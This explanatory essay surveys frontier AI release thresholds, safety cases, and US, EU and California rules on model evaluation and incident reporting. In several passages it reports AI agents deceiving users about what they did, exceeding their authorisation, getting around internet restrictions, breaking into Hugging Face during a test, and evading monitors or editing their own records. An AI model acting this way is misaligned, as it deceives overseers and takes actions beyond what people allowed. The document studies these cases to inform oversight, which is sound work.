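Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also acknowledged in the model's system card that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

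Anthropic did not base its release decision on the CB-2 finding alone. It applied protections designed for both thresholds, according to gentic.news, a technology news site. It also released the model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's card. Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

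The gentic.news article argues that thresholds for the most extreme abilities bias developers towards concluding that a model has not crossed them. This is plausible, because no one can ethically test whether a model would help someone make a new biological weapon, and substitute tests are rarely conclusive. The article recommends intermediate warning levels, which would let developers act on partial evidence.

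The wording of a threshold can also change whether a model meets it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a revision of CB-2 reported in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. The old version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher threshold, since a model could be very useful to a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

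To assess Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying tendencies. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weaker performance on the most dangerous cyber and biology tasks partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid training relevant to them. A developer can therefore limit some dangerous capabilities during training, before any threshold applies.

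Comparing a new model with an older one saves time, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. That uncertainty should also apply to models it had cleared by comparison with Fable 5.

### A model held back for its conduct

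At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not crossed a new capability threshold, but Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

The deception included sometimes giving users inaccurate accounts of what the model had and hadn't done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model would also push ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when this might be unsafe, in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) adds that Jain described a trade-off between letting a model proceed on its own and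 stopping it from taking shortcuts, which people in the industry call "laziness".

The decision shows that a propensity evaluation can stop a release, but it is hard to draw a general rule from it. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and outsiders can't tell from that what score would have met it. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by abandoning a model altogether, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train future models from the same base as GPT-6.1.

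Some behavior becomes visible only after people start using a model. In July, OpenAI paused access to a model that worked on long tasks after it behaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The company added a monitor and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. This was a reasonable test of how the monitor handled known problems, but not new ones. OpenAI later required an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as people intend, before Astra could be used more widely inside the company.

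### Safety cases

A score and a threshold leave out much of the reasoning behind a release. In industries where failures can kill people, companies often have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. To support this, it could argue that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, that the sandbox would contain an attempt, and that monitors would catch an escape in time. To gather evidence, it would test the model's behavior, try to break the sandbox, and test the monitors.

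In the argument, developers also have to explain how the protections could fail together. If each of the three failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail once in 1,000 cases. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the escapes, all three would fail once in 200 cases, even though the monitor performed well in ordinary tests.

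OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour can emerge as they become more capable.

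The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set limits at which such recognition would block progress, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. Such storage would help with agents that try to edit their own records.

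Under the proposal, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every affected run.

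These rules still leave the decision with the company's managers. The newsletter Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. It also objects to relying on a list of risks, since the most dangerous failure may be one that nobody listed.

The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to releases. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. But it says only that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it isn't clear which ones the group would review.

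### Anthropic's pause pledge

A framework is most demanding when the tests show danger and the developer has no adequate safeguard. Anthropic had pledged to pause development in that situation, but it dropped the unilateral pledge in version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

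The case for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose ground while less careful companies continued, and the dangerous models would arrive anyway. Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic assesses risk. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company now puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall judgement. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. Relying on judgement suits a period when models pass many of the tests that once ruled out danger, but it makes it harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic has broken its policy.

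The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0 of its framework, although it praised the framework as comparatively detailed. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out focused on safety comes under pressure to maximise profit. The competitive argument for dropping the pledge is reasonable, but every company in a close race could use it, and then none would stop.

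Companies do still pause work on their models. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A short pause to repair a known fault is much easier for a company to accept than one that lasts until researchers solve a hard problem, so this case is weak evidence of whether a company would accept the longer kind.

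OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Shared thresholds would address developers' fear of losing ground to rivals, but the proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

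### Whether outside findings change anything

Outside evaluators can find dangers, but developers have to act on them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published in November 2026 by Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, examines how often companies publicly did so. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

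Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The researchers selected 179 that met their criteria for significant risk and looked for a specific, proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the developer had publicly documented it and credited it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

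The researchers found that policymakers had taken up just 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A developer might fix a weakness before release without mentioning who found it, or keep quiet because describing the fix would help attackers. General assurances probably wouldn't count as responses. For example, OpenAI answered AISI's Zero Energy results by saying that the released model had stricter protections, but it did not attribute a particular change to the test. The study also can't establish that an evaluation caused a response, because a company may credit an outsider for a change it had already planned.

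The figure is strong evidence that the public usually can't check whether a test made a difference. The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. Such procedures would also make a future study more informative, because a company's silence would no longer leave open whether it had fixed the problem.

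## Laws and bills that require evaluation before or after release

Under a frontier safety framework, the developer decides what to test and how to respond to the results. Governments have begun to take over some of these decisions. European Union law requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models. The United States invites developers to submit models for government testing, and two recent bills in Congress would require evaluation.

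| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests, and when | Who receives the results | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer, before and after release; the European Commission can also run tests | The Commission's AI Office | Orders to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary | Federal agencies, before release | The agencies and, where appropriate, the developer | Nothing specified |
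| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill before Congress | The developer, before release; for the largest developers, also a licensed outside body at least every six months | The Commerce Department and, with redactions, the public | Recommended corrections or an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | Bill before Congress | The National Security Agency, before release | The National Security Agency | Release generally waits until the developer follows the agency's recommendations |

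### EU law and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can add other models, for example because they have very many users.

Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

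The Act doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way.

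Signatories to the Code must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. When testing a model, they must use state-of-the-art elicitation, match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, guard against sandbagging, and give the model a harness and tools like those it will have in use. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

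These terms address several of the weaknesses that make scores misleading. For example, a developer could hardly claim state-of-the-art elicitation if the harness for its danger tests discarded the model's reasoning after every step, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Code leaves the main judgement to the developer. Before release, a signatory compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it wrote itself, and it must not release the model if the risk is too high. It sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning by the time of release, but it doesn't need the office's approval.

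The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

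The burden of proof therefore shifts at release from the developer, whom the Code expects to show that the risk is acceptable, to the Commission, which needs solid evidence of danger before it can demand new protections on that ground. A result such as three successful attacks in ten runs could easily be disputed. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

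### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on voluntary cooperation. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses this process to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment and, if it is covered, can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

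The order's wording places this period before the release to trusted partners, so the public release may be later still, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The assessment covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons or an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. The order doesn't specify what happens if a model does badly, and it gives the government no authority to require a licence or approval for new models.

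An earlier draft of the executive order set a 90-day review period. The Next Web describes that review as mandatory, but IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes it as voluntary. Trump cancelled the draft's signing on 21 May because he feared it would weaken the country's lead in AI.

A White House official confirmed in early August that the testing framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". His statement is evidence that a developer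 will cooperate without a legal duty, but outsiders cannot find out whether another developer refused.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, but objects to a review without published criteria, deadlines or accountability. While officials were preparing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the level of ability that triggers a review but keep its test methods secret. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with published key lengths that companies can use to check whether the rules apply to them.

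### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of duty, which build on one another:

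- A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that includes the results of any catastrophic risk assessments it made under its safety framework.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, assess each model against the risk thresholds in it, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally.
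- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. It must also hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its protections are adequate.

Only large developers need a framework, so a smaller frontier developer might have no risk assessment to report. The bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and raise the computing and spending thresholds, but not lower them. That could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

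The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Protections are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. That standard is very hard to apply, because current evaluations can't quantify the chance of a catastrophe and don't measure benefits. A developer that expected its model to cure major diseases could use the standard to justify a large risk.

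The outside body recommends corrections but can't block a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed by the Secretary only with a new finding. Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

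The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order. The Commission has the same burden of proof after release. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If such a risk was the reason for the shutdown of Anthropic's models, the bill would have required the government to give written reasons and offer a hearing within weeks.

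The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Containment is a sensible addition to a bill about evaluation, since the attack happened during a test.

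Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, was rewriting it in November, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

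### The American AI Security Act

Of these measures, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring permission to release a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication. The Commerce Department would define which models the bill covers. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned use.

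The NSA would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government did not complete the review in time, the developer could release the model.

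The review deadline protects developers from delays at a slow or understaffed agency. But if an agency without enough experts ran out of time, developers could release dangerous models. The public would have trouble telling a lapsed review from one that found no problem, unless the government had to disclose which had happened.

In an earlier bill, from 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would have made participation mandatory above a set amount of computing power. Gottheimer's bill would instead have the NSA do the testing. The NSA already has the central role in the voluntary scheme.

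### Do duties written for models reach the agent?

Most of these laws and bills apply to models, but a model can do far more in a good harness than in a poor one, and a different company may make the harness. When Nvidia's harness let Claude Opus 5 clear every level of ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic had not released a new model or changed the old one. A law that requires a new evaluation only when the developer releases or changes a model would not have required one after that improvement.

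EU law distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. The Code requires signatories to test models with realistic harnesses and tools, which makes the tests more like tests of a system. Signatories must also update their report to the AI Office if new tools materially change what the model can do, or if companies start building it into products in materially different ways.

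The company that builds the new harness has fewer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a model developer's duties only if it modifies the model itself, normally with at least a third of the computing power used for the original training. Writing a harness involves no training. The finished agent may count as a high-risk system, which brings separate duties, but only if people use it for certain purposes, such as hiring or credit decisions. The original developer therefore has to notice what others have built and assess its model again.

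The FRONTIER Act's July text is less clear. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. A new harness built by the model's developer could qualify. But the definition is circular, because the developer has to judge the risk before it knows whether it has to assess it. The Commerce Department would have to write criteria to resolve this. Another company's harness probably wouldn't trigger the duty to reassess risk, because that duty falls on the company that trained and deploys the model.

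Two other provisions affect agents. Commerce officials could order a new assessment after a very large developer substantially modified its "model, system, or operations", which is broad enough to include a harness. The bill also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Developers of agents would rarely benefit from this exclusion, since the model chooses the agent's actions, but they might try to use it if a customer's harness had given the agent passwords it should not have had.

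Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, S. 2938, avoids part of the problem because it covers AI systems. For example, it defines "scheming behavior" as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators. But a law about systems has to specify who is responsible when one company trains the model and another turns it into an agent.

The laws and bills also differ on models that a developer uses only internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. That exclusion seems to cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, also applies only once a model is released or deployed. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on internal use because it explicitly includes it in its provisions on developers' risk assessments, outside reviews and emergency orders.

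It would be impractical to make everyone who writes a harness run tests for catastrophic risk, because any competent programmer can write one. Lawmakers could get most of the benefit by requiring the model's developer to test with the best harness available, and to repeat the tests when a much better one appears. The EU's Code comes closest to this.

### Guidance written for agents

Guidance on agents addresses harnesses and tools more directly, but little of it is binding. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that CAISI launched in February 2026 to support industry-written technical standards, shared protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The programme aims to let agents work safely with one another and with other software. The announcement requires no tests and sets no performance level,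 although future standards could give evaluators common methods.

In October, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation in which agents act without instruction and get around an operator's controls. One is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July without having contained its agents, a failure this practice addresses. The same article reports that NIST began a programme in July to test models on data hidden from developers, which should reduce contamination.

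*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from September that would set federal standards to help businesses and agencies find and stop unauthorised agents in their networks. This could catch problems that nobody found before release, including those caused by a badly designed harness, but it would not show in advance whether an agent was safe.

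Australia has gone furthest in requiring tests of the whole agent, although only for government agencies. An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to test how an agent handles unexpected situations and how it interacts with its tools, environment and memory. For instance, they must check whether the agent chooses the right tool, passes it accurate information, stays within its access limits and retrieves the right facts from memory. They must continue testing after the agent goes into use.

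This describes an agent better than any of the laws about models do. However, this part of the standard sets no minimum score and doesn't specify what an agency must do if its agent fails. Its advice to let agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning is also optimistic, since Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to check their work had little effect.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its government launched in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows the organisation's policies and uses its tools correctly. It also recommends testing agents both separately and together. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together, supports testing them together.

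### The case for mandatory review, and the case against

The main argument for a legal duty is that a developer can ignore a voluntary scheme when it matters most, such as when it expects a bad result or a rival is about to release a model. In a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Gottheimer called the June order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He also argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. An intelligence agency knows more than most companies about what real attackers can do, which should help it decide how much elicitation is enough.

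Delay is the most common objection. At METR's slowest and fastest published doubling times, the time horizons of the best agents grow by 11% to 26% in 30 days, and by 24% to 60% in 60 days. A company that waited while its rivals did not could lose a noticeable part of its lead. But if the rule applied to every company selling in the United States, they would all wait, and the harm would mostly be that customers got access later. Developers could also use the time for their own tests. Gottheimer denies that his bill would stifle innovation, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A 60-day limit makes the delay predictable, unlike the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models.

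Governments may also lack the staff and equipment to carry out these reviews. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. Twelve such runs would take about three weeks one after another, or about two days in parallel. A test like this would fit within a 30-day review, but AISI needed five months to build it. Reviewers would have to prepare their tests well before a model arrived and keep building harder ones as models solved them.

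That requires steady funding. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The FRONTIER Act instead makes the largest developers hire licensed private bodies. This would spare the government some work, but officials would still need enough expertise to license those bodies and defend an emergency order at a hearing.

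Critics can also point out that the tests are immature. A government that blocked a model because it exceeded a fixed score might be responding to chance or a faulty grader, and one that cleared a model might have failed to elicit its abilities. These are good reasons not to write a score into law, but weaker reasons to leave the decision entirely to the developer, which has the same imperfect tests and a commercial interest in release. A law can require testing and access for reviewers, and let them consider all the evidence.

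Classified benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data, but outside researchers can't check the NSA's tests for faults as they did with SWE-bench and τ-bench. De Mooy's proposal to publish the thresholds would make the review more predictable but wouldn't reveal errors in how the tests are graded. The NSA could let cleared experts from other agencies or allied institutes audit its tests.

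The dispute over state AI laws is as much about who should regulate as about whether anyone should. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and do little for consumers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect children from AI and regulate how people use it.

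Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the June draft's broader federal override, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill sets no delay for its override, but it gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework, and the largest must hire a suitable outside body within a year of the first one being licensed. State duties could therefore end well before the federal duties that replace them begin.

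Trahan's reported rewrite would remove most of this problem, because stricter state laws would stay in force. Companies would then have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones, which the bill's Republican sponsors wanted to avoid. As a compromise, the federal law could replace a state duty only once the matching federal duty had taken effect.

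## Duties to publish results and report incidents

A developer can test a model thoroughly and tell nobody what it found. Disclosure laws address that problem, and the main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), creates four separate flows of information:

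- The developer publishes its safety framework.
- A transparency report, also public, accompanies each new or substantially modified model.
- Summaries of the risks from using models inside the company go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Incident reports go to the same office, and the public has no right to see them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but large ones must also have a framework and send the confidential summaries.

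The framework must cover ten topics. On evaluation, the developer must describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, how it uses outside parties to assess risk, and how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. The law doesn't set thresholds or name tests, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

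Making developers' testing promises legally binding gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. A company that promises a specific test breaks the law if it skips that test, but a violation is much harder to identify if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

In its transparency report, a smaller developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. But the law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out the harness, the number of runs and the budget.

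Large developers send the confidential summaries every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the office in writing. These summaries matter because the public reports are due only when a company releases a model to outside users, and it may use a powerful model internally for months before that or never release it.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

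A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them, so SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to report.

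SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across escaped agents while repairing a network fault might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

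Whistleblowers are important because the state has few other ways to find out whether a company is telling the truth. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on tips, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the law's text supports this claim. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law requires none. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

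### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Any of these events qualifies:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
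- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. As in the FRONTIER Act, such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

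Harm during internal testing can count as a reportable incident, because the definition doesn't require the developer to have released the model. The state must also ask on its reporting form whether the incident involved internal use. The level of harm is the harder requirement to meet, since only the deception clause can apply before someone is hurt or the damage is enormous.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The attack injured nobody, so only the clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied. That clause has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exception wouldn't obviously have excluded the attack. However, the agents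 may have exploited a weak sandbox without deceiving OpenAI, and it is debatable whether the attack demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, as the clause requires. The state's reading is defensible, though a court might have reached a different one.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it was a mistake to settle for this law after Governor Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047. In August, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

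A better definition may take a long time to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal proposal that uses the same phrase, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed the law, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

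### California, New York and the European Union compared

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to match SB 53 much more closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
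|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What the developer must report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Incidents defined much as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
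| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | The state government, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
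| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

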